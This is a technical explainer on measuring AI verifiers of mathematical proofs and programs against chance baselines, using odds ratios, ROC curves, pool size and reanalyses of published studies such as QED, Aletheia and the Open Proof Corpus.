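| Accepts 3 correct and 12 incorrect | 75% | 12.5% | 87% | 81% | 0.27 |

Kappa still depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that are correct. If half the candidates in the pool were correct, the same TPR and FPR would give a kappa of 0.63 instead of 0.27. Kappas from test sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

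Balanced accuracy would stay at 81%, but two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can differ in ways that matter a lot to the reviewer. A stricter verifier with a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 2.5% also scores 81%. At a base rate of 4%, about half of the candidates it accepts are correct, compared with a fifth for the first verifier. Kappa does differ here, at 0.56 for the stricter verifier and 0.27 for the first.

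### Partial credit

Some verifiers give marks, often out of 7 as in mathematics competitions. For these, the baseline is a grader that gives every proof the same mark.

Suppose that 80 of 100 proofs deserve a mark of 0, 16 deserve 2 and 4 deserve 7. Giving every proof 0 matches the right mark 80% of the time, and its average error is only 0.6 marks. A verifier with an average error of 0.5 marks therefore has an error only a sixth lower than giving every proof 0.

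The best constant is the median mark if the tester measures average error, the mean for squared error and the most common mark for exact agreement. Any of these can be harder to beat than shuffling. If a grader gave out the right marks in random order, its average error would be 1.02. A verifier that used the same mix of marks and had an average error of 0.8 would do better than the shuffle but worse than always giving 0.

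A verifier can also have a larger average error than the constant mark and still be useful. One that gives 2 to proofs that deserve 0, 4 to those that deserve 2, and 7 to those that deserve 7 has an average error of 1.92, but it ranks every proof correctly. The constant mark ties all the proofs, so a reviewer using it to choose among them would do no better than chance.

### How acceptance changes the odds

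The reviewer most needs to know how likely an accepted candidate is to be correct. This is easiest to calculate using odds, the ratio of correct to incorrect candidates. In the example, the odds before any verdict are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24.

Of all candidates, a share p × TPR is both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p) × FPR is incorrect and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

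Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by TPR/FPR. For the verifier in the table, this ratio is 75/12.5 = 6, so the odds rise from 1:24 to 1:4. The chance of being correct is then 20%, which matches the 3 correct candidates among the 15 accepted, and the enrichment factor is 5. Rejection multiplies the odds by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), here 2/7, which lowers them to 1:84 and matches the 1 correct and 84 incorrect candidates rejected.

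Aksu (2026) states and proves this rule in *Odds Law*. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so verdicts from a grader that accepts at random carry no information. If the ratio is below 1, swapping the accept and reject verdicts makes it greater than 1. At a base rate of 4%, an accepted candidate is more likely right than wrong only if the ratio exceeds 24. The grader must meet the same condition to be more accurate than rejecting every candidate.

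Requiring two verifiers to accept a candidate multiplies their ratios, as long as their errors are independent among correct candidates and among incorrect ones. Two verifiers, each with a ratio of 6, would have a combined ratio of 36 and raise an accepted candidate's chance of being correct from 4% to 60%, but they would accept only 56% of the correct candidates.

Language-model judges often make the same mistakes, so their errors are far from independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed published verdicts from eight judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

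Iyengar also compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, the majority raised the TPR from 93.1% to 95.5% but the FPR from 50.7% to 53.4%, so TPR/FPR fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the FPR fell by a quarter and the TPR rose by 7%, which raised the ratio by about 43%. Extra verdicts make an accepted answer more trustworthy only if they raise this ratio, which can happen even when the FPR rises, if the TPR rises by a larger proportion.

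### An 88% accurate judge at two base rates

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can judge proofs. It contains 5,062 proofs written by six language models for 1,010 problems, mostly from school competitions. Thirteen human judges, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect. A proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least 5 marks out of 7. By this standard, 43% were correct.

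The two best models each agreed with the human verdict on 88.1% of proofs, by majority vote over five runs. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 85.4% with a single run. The other was a much smaller model that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained on the corpus. Human judges agreed with each other on 90.4% of proofs.

The human figure is how often two people agreed when they marked the same proof, which happened for roughly 10% of proofs. If their errors were independent, each person was wrong about 5% of the time. The model's figure needs the same correction, because some of its disagreements with the human labels must be errors in those labels. If the model's errors were also independent of the human errors, its true accuracy would be about 92%, compared with 95% for a person.

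The 43% is the share of correct proofs in the whole corpus, but the model scores come from 293 proofs held back from training. The share of correct proofs in this subset can't be worked out from its published baseline of 53.2%, which comes from rejecting proofs shorter than 100 characters and guessing at random on the rest. Random guessing averages 50% whatever the share of correct proofs, so the extra 3.2 points come only from rejecting a few very short proofs.

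If the subset has the same balance as the corpus, rejecting every proof would score 57%, a stronger baseline. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4% with a single run, about four points more. With 293 proofs, a difference that small could easily be luck.

An accuracy of 88.1% also doesn't determine the TPR and FPR. If the errors are symmetric, the judge accepts 88.1% of correct proofs and 11.9% of incorrect ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 7.4. With 43% of proofs correct, 85% of accepted proofs are correct. At the example's base rate of 4%, only 24% of accepted proofs are correct.

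The table shows how much depends on that assumption. Each row has an accuracy of 88.1% when 43% of proofs are correct.

| Type of error | TPR | FPR | Accepted proofs correct, 43% base rate | Accepted proofs correct, 4% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong acceptances | 100% | 20.9% | 78% | 17% |
| Symmetric | 88.1% | 11.9% | 85% | 24% |
| Only wrong rejections | 72.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

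Human judges have the same problem. If 4% of proofs were correct and a person misjudged 5% of the correct proofs and 5% of the incorrect ones, fewer than half of the proofs they accepted would be correct.

A judge's error rates also may not carry over to a harder pool, because they can change with the problems and with the model that wrote the proofs. In single runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91.6% of the proofs by OpenAI's o3 but only 79.4% of its own. Three of the four models in this comparison did worst on their own proofs. The same model often writes and judges all the proofs in a pool, so the lower figure may be the relevant one. If a judge were 79.4% accurate on both correct and incorrect proofs, about 14% of the proofs it accepted in the example pool would be correct.

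### Generating more candidates

If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a pool of N candidates contains at least one correct candidate with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which increases with N. At p = 0.04, this probability is 34% for 10 candidates and 98% for 100. Picking one candidate at random still succeeds 4% of the time, because the expected share of correct candidates is the same in a larger pool.

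Now add a verifier, and let the system return one of the accepted candidates at random. If it accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Let a = p × TPR be the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s = a + (1 − p) × FPR the probability that it is accepted at all. The probability of success is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the probability that an accepted candidate is correct, and the second is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the N candidates. In Iyengar's proof, the candidates arrive in random order, so picking a random accepted candidate is the same as taking the first accepted one. The number of others the verifier would have accepted doesn't affect whether that one is correct.

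As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s. The table uses a verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%.

| Candidates generated | Pool contains a correct one | Random pick is correct | Random accepted pick is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 4.0% | 20.7% |
| 25 | 64.0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 4.0% | 27.3% |

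Going from 25 candidates to 100 makes it nearly certain that the pool contains a correct one, but raises the success rate by less than one percentage point. The 27% ceiling follows from the odds rule, since multiplying odds of 1 to 24 by 9 gives 9 to 24. Only a higher TPR/FPR can raise it. A perfect TPR would raise the ceiling to 29%, whereas cutting the FPR from 10% to 1% would raise it to 79%.

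The ceiling applies to a system that returns one candidate. A reviewer who read five accepted candidates from a large pool would find a correct one about 80% of the time.

With a single candidate, the verifier slightly hurts performance, because it sometimes rejects a correct candidate and leaves nothing to return. Iyengar found a larger effect with a coding agent and a language model that checked its work. When the agent made one attempt at each software issue, accepting only attempts that the model scored at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Using no verifier was best with one attempt, a lenient threshold was best with two, and a stricter threshold was best with four or more.

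Taking the first accepted candidate also saves work, because the system can then stop generating. The verifier in the table accepts 13.2% of candidates, so it takes an average of 7.6 candidates to get one accepted. In Iyengar's simulation on programming problems, stopping there lowered cost by 5–25% and kept success about the same.

### Hard problems and false positives

As with the chance baseline, an average over problems doesn't show how much their difficulty varies. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, solves the problems in one 128-problem sample of the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average, but Iyengar reports that it almost never solves 44 of them.

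When the model can't solve a problem, a larger pool only gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. With a false positive rate of 10%, it accepts at least one of ten wrong candidates 65% of the time, and at least one of 100 almost every time. A system that usually returns nothing with one candidate therefore almost always returns a wrong answer with 100.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, showed this with programming tasks. They kept generating programs until one passed the task's original tests, then ran a much more thorough set of tests on it. The share of false positives rose with the number of attempts allowed. Easy tasks usually produced a correct program within a few attempts, so the later acceptances came from harder tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

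They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with computing treated as free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. At lower penalties, the best limit varied a lot between models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

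They also found that programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. In some cases, a weaker model's passing programs were correct less often than a stronger model's first attempts, a gap that repeated sampling cannot close.

In Iyengar's replication, the original tests had a higher FPR for stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the previous point, because the FPR is the share of wrong programs that pass, and the share of passing programs that are wrong also depends on how many programs are correct to begin with. Suppose the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. By the odds rule, about 12% of the weaker model's accepted programs would then be wrong, but only 3% of the stronger model's, because the stronger model writes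 far fewer wrong programs.

For verifiers that give scores, adjusting the threshold can remove the first effect. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker Llama model using 19 scoring models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. When the thresholds were set to accept 90% of each model's correct answers, nine did, about as many as expected by chance. Anyone who changes the generator should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again, even if the verifier stays the same.

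### Choosing the highest score

Many systems return the candidate with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. Whether this works in a large pool depends on the TPR/FPR for the candidates with the very highest scores. This ratio is the slope at the start of the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the acceptance threshold moves from strictest to most lenient. The area under the whole curve is the AUROC.

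Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derived how often the top-scoring candidate is correct from this curve and p. With two candidates, only the AUROC matters. Both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the verifier picks it with a probability equal to the AUROC. The success rate is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC.

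With p = 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.9, this is 7.1%, compared with 4% for a random pick and 7.8% for an oracle.

In a very large pool, the winner almost always comes from the extreme top of the score range, so how the verifier orders the other candidates no longer matters. The success rate approaches the value that the odds rule gives with the slope at the start of the curve in place of TPR/FPR. It approaches 100% if some correct candidates outscore every possible incorrect one, and zero if only incorrect candidates get the highest scores.

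A verifier with a high AUROC can therefore pick worse than chance. Suppose a judge gives every correct candidate a 9 and every incorrect candidate a lower score, except for the 1% of incorrect candidates that contain an especially convincing false argument, which get a 10. Correct candidates outrank 99% of incorrect ones, so the AUROC is 0.99. The table compares picking the highest-scoring candidate with accepting every candidate that scores at least 9 and picking one of those at random.

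| Candidates generated | Pool contains a correct one | Highest score is correct | Random pick among scores of 9 and 10 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 34% | 31% | 32% |
| 40 | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| 100 | 98% | 37% | 80% |
| 400 | 100% | 2% | 81% |

Picking the highest score works best with about 40 candidates. By 400, the pool almost certainly contains a convincing wrong candidate, and the success rate has fallen below the 4% expected from a random pick. Treating scores of 9 and 10 as equal avoids the decline but discards information that would normally be useful.

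Dorner and colleagues prove that a larger pool can make this kind of selection worse only if the ROC curve is not concave, that is, if somewhere on the scale higher-scoring candidates are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones. In the table, this happens at the very top of the scale. The judge can give such scores to only 1% of incorrect candidates, so a test on small pools could miss the problem.

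Results on small pools place almost no limits on results on large ones. Dorner and colleagues show that for any verifier whose success rate levels off below 100%, there could be two others with almost the same results up to any chosen pool size. With large enough pools, one of these always succeeds and the other always fails. Assuming that success is a concave function of pool size rules out the one that always fails, but not the one that always succeeds.

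They saw a mild version of this with real models. They generated 1,000 solutions to one GSM8K problem and had several verifier models score them. The verifiers picked almost equally well from pools of up to three solutions, but their results diverged as the pools grew. On the full GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter verifier matched a 32-billion-parameter one in small pools but fell behind in larger ones. A tester should therefore use pools as large as the ones the reviewer will face, since neither the AUROC nor a good result with four candidates guarantees much about performance with 100.

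Dorner and colleagues also compared picking the highest-scoring candidate with generating candidates until one passes a set threshold. With a concave curve, the threshold method does at least as well for the same average number of candidates. Both methods approach the same performance as the number of candidates grows, so the advantage of the threshold method is that it can reach a given performance with fewer candidates.

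### When larger pools help

The 2021 system for school word problems got worse beyond about 400 candidates. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the search had begun to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. This fits the pattern in the table, but the figure of 400 is specific to that generator and verifier.

Four years later, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found the opposite trend. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write up to 200 solutions per question and judge each one up to 50 times, then took the solution with the highest average score. To separate the verifier's performance from the benefit of having more chances at a right answer, they looked only at questions where at least one solution had the right final answer. Success on these questions still rose with the number of solutions.

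With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 10% and p = 0.04, the simple accept-or-reject model predicts that success among pools that contain a correct candidate falls from 62% with ten candidates to 28% with 100. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by the quality of the correct solutions. Some are rigorous and easy to check, while others reach the right answer but skip a difficult step. A larger pool is more likely to include a rigorous, easily checked solution, which can score higher than any of the wrong ones.

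One problem from the 2024 AIME illustrates this. Only one of the 200 solutions had the right answer, and it received an average score of 0.98. The most common wrong answer appeared 124 times and scored 0.36, and the highest-scoring wrong answer scored 0.76. A majority vote would have chosen the most common wrong answer, but the verifier picked the correct solution.

In terms of the ROC curve, the verifier's highest scores went to correct solutions. If 10% of correct candidates outscored every incorrect one, a pool with p = 0.04 would contain at least one of these top-scoring candidates 33% of the time with 100 candidates and 98% of the time with 1,000. Larger pools also contain more of the convincing wrong solutions that may have caused the decline in 2021. Which effect is stronger depends on whether correct or incorrect solutions get the highest scores, and no theorem can determine that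 for a new verifier.

The 2025 result warrants caution because the AIME set had only 15 questions and the trends came from repeatedly drawing smaller samples from one large run. Zhao and colleagues also labelled solutions by their final answers, so flawed reasoning could count as correct. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning and found that solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning inflated pass@N more than other measures. The chance that a large pool contains a sound proof may therefore be well below the published figure.

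The way a verifier compares candidates also affects how much a larger pool helps. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, chose among eight of its own proofs for each of 60 problems, and people marked all eight. Its choices stopped improving at a pool of about five proofs when it gave each proof a verdict or a mark out of 7, but kept improving up to eight when it compared the proofs in pairs. This may be partly because pairwise comparison can separate proofs that would otherwise receive the same verdict or mark.

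### Measuring before choosing

Since the best pool size depends on the problems, the generator and the verifier, Iyengar suggests measuring all three on a small labelled sample. The method, SPLIT, typically uses 8 to 64 labelled candidates per problem. It estimates how difficulty and error rates vary, puts these estimates into the success formula, and chooses how many candidates to generate, with which model, and how strictly to verify them.

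On problems outside the sample, versions of this method came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Fixed rules such as always using the strongest model or always asking for more verdicts each lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The study is a single-author preprint, some of its verifiers are simulated, and its data come from earlier public releases, so the numbers may not carry over to current models. Its formula also assumes that candidates are independent, which would not hold if a large pool contained near copies.

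Tests with real verifiers confirm that neither way of choosing is always better. On MATH-500, taking the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weaker verifiers, gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time. Choosing among the answers that language-model judges accepted gave a correct one about 81% of the time. On GPQA, choosing by Weaver score gave a correct answer only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using a single judge's verdict.

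Predicting how a larger pool will perform is still difficult, especially when the system takes the highest-scoring candidate. For programs checked by real tests, SPLIT's forecasts for pools of up to 8,192 candidates were off by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 points for extending the trend. For the highest-scoring attempt of a coding agent, they were off by 3.3 points, about twice the error of extending the trend. The forecasts also depended heavily on the assumed shape of the top of the score distribution. Replacing the observed top scores with a bell curve changed an overestimate of 5 points to an underestimate of 7.

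## What published verifiers gain over chance

Papers that test verifiers often don't report what a random ordering would achieve on the same pools, though some give enough detail to calculate it. The chance values, enrichment factors and normalised gains below are calculated from published figures unless credited to a study.

These calculations need every output in the pool to be labeled right or wrong. Tests in which a verifier chooses among answers already known to be right or wrong have these labels, but most systems that screen attempts at open problems lack them, because experts read only what the verifier accepts.

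### Nine solutions, four of them correct

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 70 research-level questions from mathematics faculty. For each question they assembled nine solutions by AI models, four correct and five incorrect, so a random pick is correct 44.4% of the time. People checked each solution by comparing its final answer with the question author's and then reading the derivation.

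The verifier scores a solution by how much it helps a language model answer related questions. The model receives the original question and the solution as a worked example, then makes many attempts at a related question with a known answer. The solution's score is the model's success rate on one or two such questions, on the theory that only a sound method will help with them. The faculty who wrote the original questions also wrote the related ones, and a new research problem doesn't come with that expert help.

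The table compares this method with the same language model acting as an ordinary judge and with two reward models, which developers train to score answers.

| Ranking method | Top choice correct | Share of the correct solutions in the top five | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordering (calculated) | 44.4% | 55.6% | 0.50 |
| Consequence-based, GPT-OSS-120B | 76.3% | 83.0% | 0.80 |
| Judge, GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.9% | 0.71 |
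| Reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B | 43.5% | 55.4% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, AceMath-72B | 8.2% | 29.9% | 0.21 |

For the top choice, the consequence-based method has a normalised gain of 57% and the judge 41%. With 70 questions, the 95% interval around the method's 76% accuracy runs from roughly 65% to 84%, so the method clearly beats chance, but its lead over the judge is less certain. When a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, did both jobs, top-choice accuracy differed by only 2.5 points, and with Qwen3-235B the judge put more of the correct solutions in the top five (80.0% against 74.2%).

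The Nemotron reward model is at chance on all three measures, which is hard to see without the first row. AceMath is far below chance, and reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.79, about the same as the best method in the table. Reversing a ranking after seeing the results isn't a valid way to choose a verifier, but the result suggests that something simple separates the right solutions from the wrong ones in these pools. It may be which AI system wrote each solution. The solutions came from five systems of different strength, so a verifier that gives lower scores to the style of the stronger ones would rank the pool backwards.

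Son and colleagues also found that their method separated correct from incorrect solutions on questions that the scoring model usually fails. This doesn't show how well the method works when correct candidates are rare, because every pool had four correct solutions out of nine, however hard the question. The study didn't test whether an AUROC of 0.80 would carry over to the pool of 100 with four correct. If it did, and the scores of correct and incorrect solutions followed bell curves of equal width, top-5 success would be about 77%.

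### Marks for competition proofs

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues built ProofGrader, which marks proofs from 0 to 7. It combines several gradings by OpenAI's o3, each made with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Its marks differ from those of human experts by 0.93 on average, which is clearly better than the best constant grader could do. That grader would give every proof a 1, the median of the experts' marks for the 435 proofs in the data set. Its average error would be at least 1.38, because the experts' mean mark is 2.38.

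The selection test used 29 problems from 2025 competitions, with 16 proofs each. The proofs that ProofGrader chose earned an average human mark of 4.14, which according to Ma and colleagues closes "78% of the gap". Calculating a normalised gain from this mark also requires the average mark of all the proofs, which is what a random pick would earn, and the average mark of the best proof for each problem. The study's conference poster shows both averages as curves but doesn't give their values or define where the gap begins.

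ProofGrader's normalised gain over chance is 78% if the gap to the oracle is measured from a random pick. If the gap is measured from something better, such as a simpler judge, the gain over chance is higher, because ProofGrader's shortfall from the oracle is a smaller fraction of the wider gap between chance and the oracle. The gain is therefore at least 78%, provided that the starting point is no worse than chance.

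An average mark is also a poor guide to how often the chosen proof is correct. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, used the same 29 pools and counted a proof as correct if it earned at least 6 marks. Only 14 of the pools contain a correct proof, so even an oracle would return one for only 48% of the problems. On the other 15, choosing a proof with 4 marks instead of 2 raises the average but still doesn't provide a usable proof. ProofGrader also had the reference solution, which doesn't exist for an open problem.

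### Recognising style instead of mathematics

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested judges on 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions, with labels that came mostly from two or more human graders or from official results. Their main results don't state what share of the proofs were correct, but one judge's results can be used to calculate an upper limit. With a general-purpose prompt, a Qwen3-30B model accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, and 18.3% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Since it rejected almost no correct proofs, at most 18.3% of the whole pool was correct.

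With a stricter prompt, the same model accepted 87.1% of the correct proofs, and 57.6% of all the proofs it accepted were correct. Its TPR/FPR was therefore at least 6, so at a base rate of 4%, at least a fifth of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

A second test gave a much weaker result. Mahdavi and colleagues took 19 hard competition problems with numerical answers and generated equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each, so a judge could not beat chance by recognising easy problems. Under the strict prompt, 64.9% of the solutions the judge accepted had the right answer, compared with 50% by chance, which gives a TPR/FPR of 1.8. The judge accepted only 15.5% of the solutions with right answers.

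Reinforcement learning on about 3,000 labelled proofs produced the same split. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 22.9% to 54.0% with one prompt, but on the balanced set that share rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model mainly learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated, without getting better at the mathematics.

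On the Open Proof Corpus, a rule with no mathematical content was right about 65.1% of the test proofs, more often than GPT-4.1. It accepted a proof only if the text contained three dashes in a row and the problem didn't mention a triangle. These features help predict correctness because AI models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which were right more often than the others, use dashes to separate the parts of a proof. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the text reached 75.3%. A judge with 75% accuracy on this set therefore does better than chance, but no better than a classifier that doesn't check the steps of a proof.

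### Choosing programs and agent runs

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a random baseline. A language model wrote 64 programs for each problem, and the baseline picks one of these programs at random. The labels came from the benchmarks' test suites.

The verifier is a language model trained to compare two candidate programs and search for a valid input on which their outputs differ. The system collects 512 inputs from these comparisons, runs every candidate on them, and selects a program by majority voting. A program gets a vote for each input on which its output is the most common, and the program with the most votes wins. The table gives success rates for programs written by the smaller of two generators, a 30-billion-parameter model.

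| Benchmark | Random pick | Reward model | Vote on random inputs | Vote on the verifier's inputs | Enrichment factor (calculated) | Minimum normalised gain (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 68.0% | 70.4% | 73.7% | 1.11 | 22% |
| USACO | 62.8% | 61.9% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 1.19 | 31% |
| CodeForces | 33.2% | 32.8% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 1.40 | 20% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 29.3% | 34.1% | 34.9% | 1.21 | 8% |
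| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 13.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% | 1.55 | 11% |

The oracle score, which is the share of problems with at least one passing program among the 64, is missing. The last column is calculated as if it were 100%, so the true gains are higher. The difference is probably largest on the hard benchmarks at the bottom of the table, where more pools are likely to have no passing program.

Averaged over the five benchmarks and both generators, voting on randomly generated inputs achieves about three-fifths of the trained verifier's lead over a random pick. The reward model did worse than a random pick in seven of ten comparisons with 64 candidates, but in only three of ten with eight. One would expect this pattern if the reward model often gave its very highest scores to wrong programs.

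The labels have errors too. The verifier found an input on which two programs that had passed every benchmark test gave different outputs, 159 and 167, so at least one of the programs was wrong.

Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, produce long records that are hard to grade. A language model asked for a mark out of 20 normally returns its most likely mark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this left 27% of comparisons tied. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. It also repeats the grading and uses several criteria.

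One paper used 200 recorded runs to measure how often its verifier scored a successful run above a failed run of the same task. The coarsest version did so 73.1% of the time, and refinements raised this to 78.3% in the best version. This measure is a within-problem AUROC, so chance is 50%, and the normalised gain over chance is 46% for the coarsest version and 57% for the best.

In Kwok and colleagues' main result, the selected runs solved 86.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks. To see how much of this is due to selection, a reader needs the success rate of a random run from the same pool. If an oracle's success rate were 95%, the normalised gain would be 23% if a random run succeeded 84% of the time, and 55% if it succeeded 76% of the time. The paper's oracle figure of 98.9% is for a different pool, which combines the runs of every system on the benchmark's leaderboard.

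### When experts read only what the verifier accepts

Labels are much scarcer for open problems. QED, an open-source system by An, Ye and colleagues (2026), writes proofs with one set of AI agents and checks them with another. Seven experts or groups of experts supplied 18 research projects with no known solution. In the runs where GPT-5.5 was the verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts confirmed all 17.

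This record is impressive, but it doesn't show how far the verifier beats chance, because An and colleagues report no expert labels for the 197 rejected proofs. If none of those was correct, the base rate was 17/214, or 7.9%. Seventeen proofs picked at random would then contain 1.35 correct ones on average, so the enrichment factor would be 12.6, but it would be lower if any of the rejected proofs were correct.

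| Correct proofs among the 197 rejected | Base rate | Correct in 17 random picks, on average | Enrichment factor | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 1.35 | 12.6 | 100% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 2.1 | 7.9 | 63% |
| 50 | 31.3% | 5.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| 197 | 100% | 17 | 1 | 8% |

Unlike the last row, the second is not absurd for research problems. QED's verifier also fails proofs for faulty citations, vague wording in the key steps and departures from the agreed plan, so it may well reject some that are mathematically sound.

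Even without the base rate, the 17 confirmations are evidence that the verifier does better than chance. If acceptance had nothing to do with correctness, more than about 84% of all the candidates would have to be correct for the probability of 17 correct proofs in a row to reach 5%. The verifier's decisions therefore almost certainly carry some information about correctness, but how much is unknown.

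None of the 17 accepted proofs was found to be wrong. An and colleagues describe this as a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but a false positive rate is the share of incorrect proofs that are accepted, and 17 is the number of accepted proofs. The result instead limits the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. At 95% confidence, that share could be as high as about 16% if the cases are independent. They may not be, because QED solved only five of the 18 projects, and several of the accepted proofs may concern the same problem. If the 17 amount to five independent cases, the limit rises to 45%.

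A random pick from all 214 candidates often comes from a project that the system never solved, so a verifier could beat this baseline just by recognising the tractable projects. If the projects with accepted proofs had produced 60 of the candidates, the enrichment factor within those projects could be at most 60/17, or 3.5.

A little more reading would narrow the range. If experts read 30 of the 197 rejected proofs, chosen at random, and found none correct, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 17 of the 197 were correct. The enrichment factor over the whole set would then be at least 6.3. An and colleagues say they limited how much they asked of the experts because the experts were volunteers with little time.

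Google DeepMind's screening of the Erdős problems has the same gap but is more informative about the verifier's errors. Thomas Bloom collects these questions, left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in an online database. In December 2025, DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on the 700 still marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 responses. Human graders could reach a verdict on 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 correctly addressed the intended question.

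Of the settled responses, 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% were meaningfully correct. Whether either figure beats chance depends on the 488 problems that the verifier did not pass. The screening did better than random selection at finding technically correct responses if fewer than 154 of those problems had one, and at finding meaningfully correct responses if fewer than 32 did. The figure of 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, is only a lower bound on the base rate of meaningfully correct responses.

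The gap between 63 and 13 would have remained even with a verifier that never made a mathematical error, because the other 50 responses solved problems that were badly stated or that Aletheia had misread, often ones with trivial answers. Feng and colleagues found that checking for these flaws and searching for earlier solutions took longer than any other part of the work. Five of the 13 seemed to be new.

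FAR finds its own research problems to solve. Techno-Science reports that in a combinatorics trial, it extracted 4,717 open questions from published papers and produced 1,050 answers that it presented as new. Other AI agents accepted 598 of these, and a final stage selected 77 that seemed interesting enough to show mathematicians. FAR's developers examined 15 and found all of them correct, though one was already known.

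Fifteen correct answers out of 15 would be strong evidence against chance if few of the 1,050 were correct. But if 90% were correct, 15 random picks would all be correct about a fifth of the time, so the evidence would be weak. The developers also picked the 15 that interested them most, so the result is weak evidence about the other 62 on the shortlist, and weaker still about the 521 accepted answers that weren't shortlisted.

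The table puts the three screenings side by side, with the highest enrichment factor that each could have if no rejected candidate were correct.

| System | Candidates | Accepted | Settled by people | Correct | Highest possible enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QED | 214 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 12.6 |
| Aletheia | 700 | 212 | 200 | 63 (13 meaningfully) | 3.3 |
| FAR | 1,050 | 598 | 15 | 15 | 1.8 |

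That maximum depends only on how strict the verifier is. A verifier that accepted 17 of QED's proofs at random would have the same maximum of 12.6 but an average of 1.

Newer work is larger in scale but still doesn't supply the missing labels. In *Bolzano* (October 2026), Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues ran a system of prover and verifier agents on about 3,800 open problems from research papers and report solving about 200. For papers accepted at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the papers' own authors confirmed four answers. The 5% success rate measures the provers and the verifier together. Separating them would require knowing how many of the rejected proofs were correct.

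### Which results can be compared

In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark accuracy and a claim about an open problem are different achievements, not levels on a single scale. Correcting for chance does not remove that difference, and it helps compare two studies only when they use the same measure on similar pools.

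The consequence-based and agent-run scores match most closely, with best normalised gains of 59% and 57%. Both studies report an AUROC. But one figure comes from solutions to mathematics questions and the other from software tasks, and neither study used the other's pools, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

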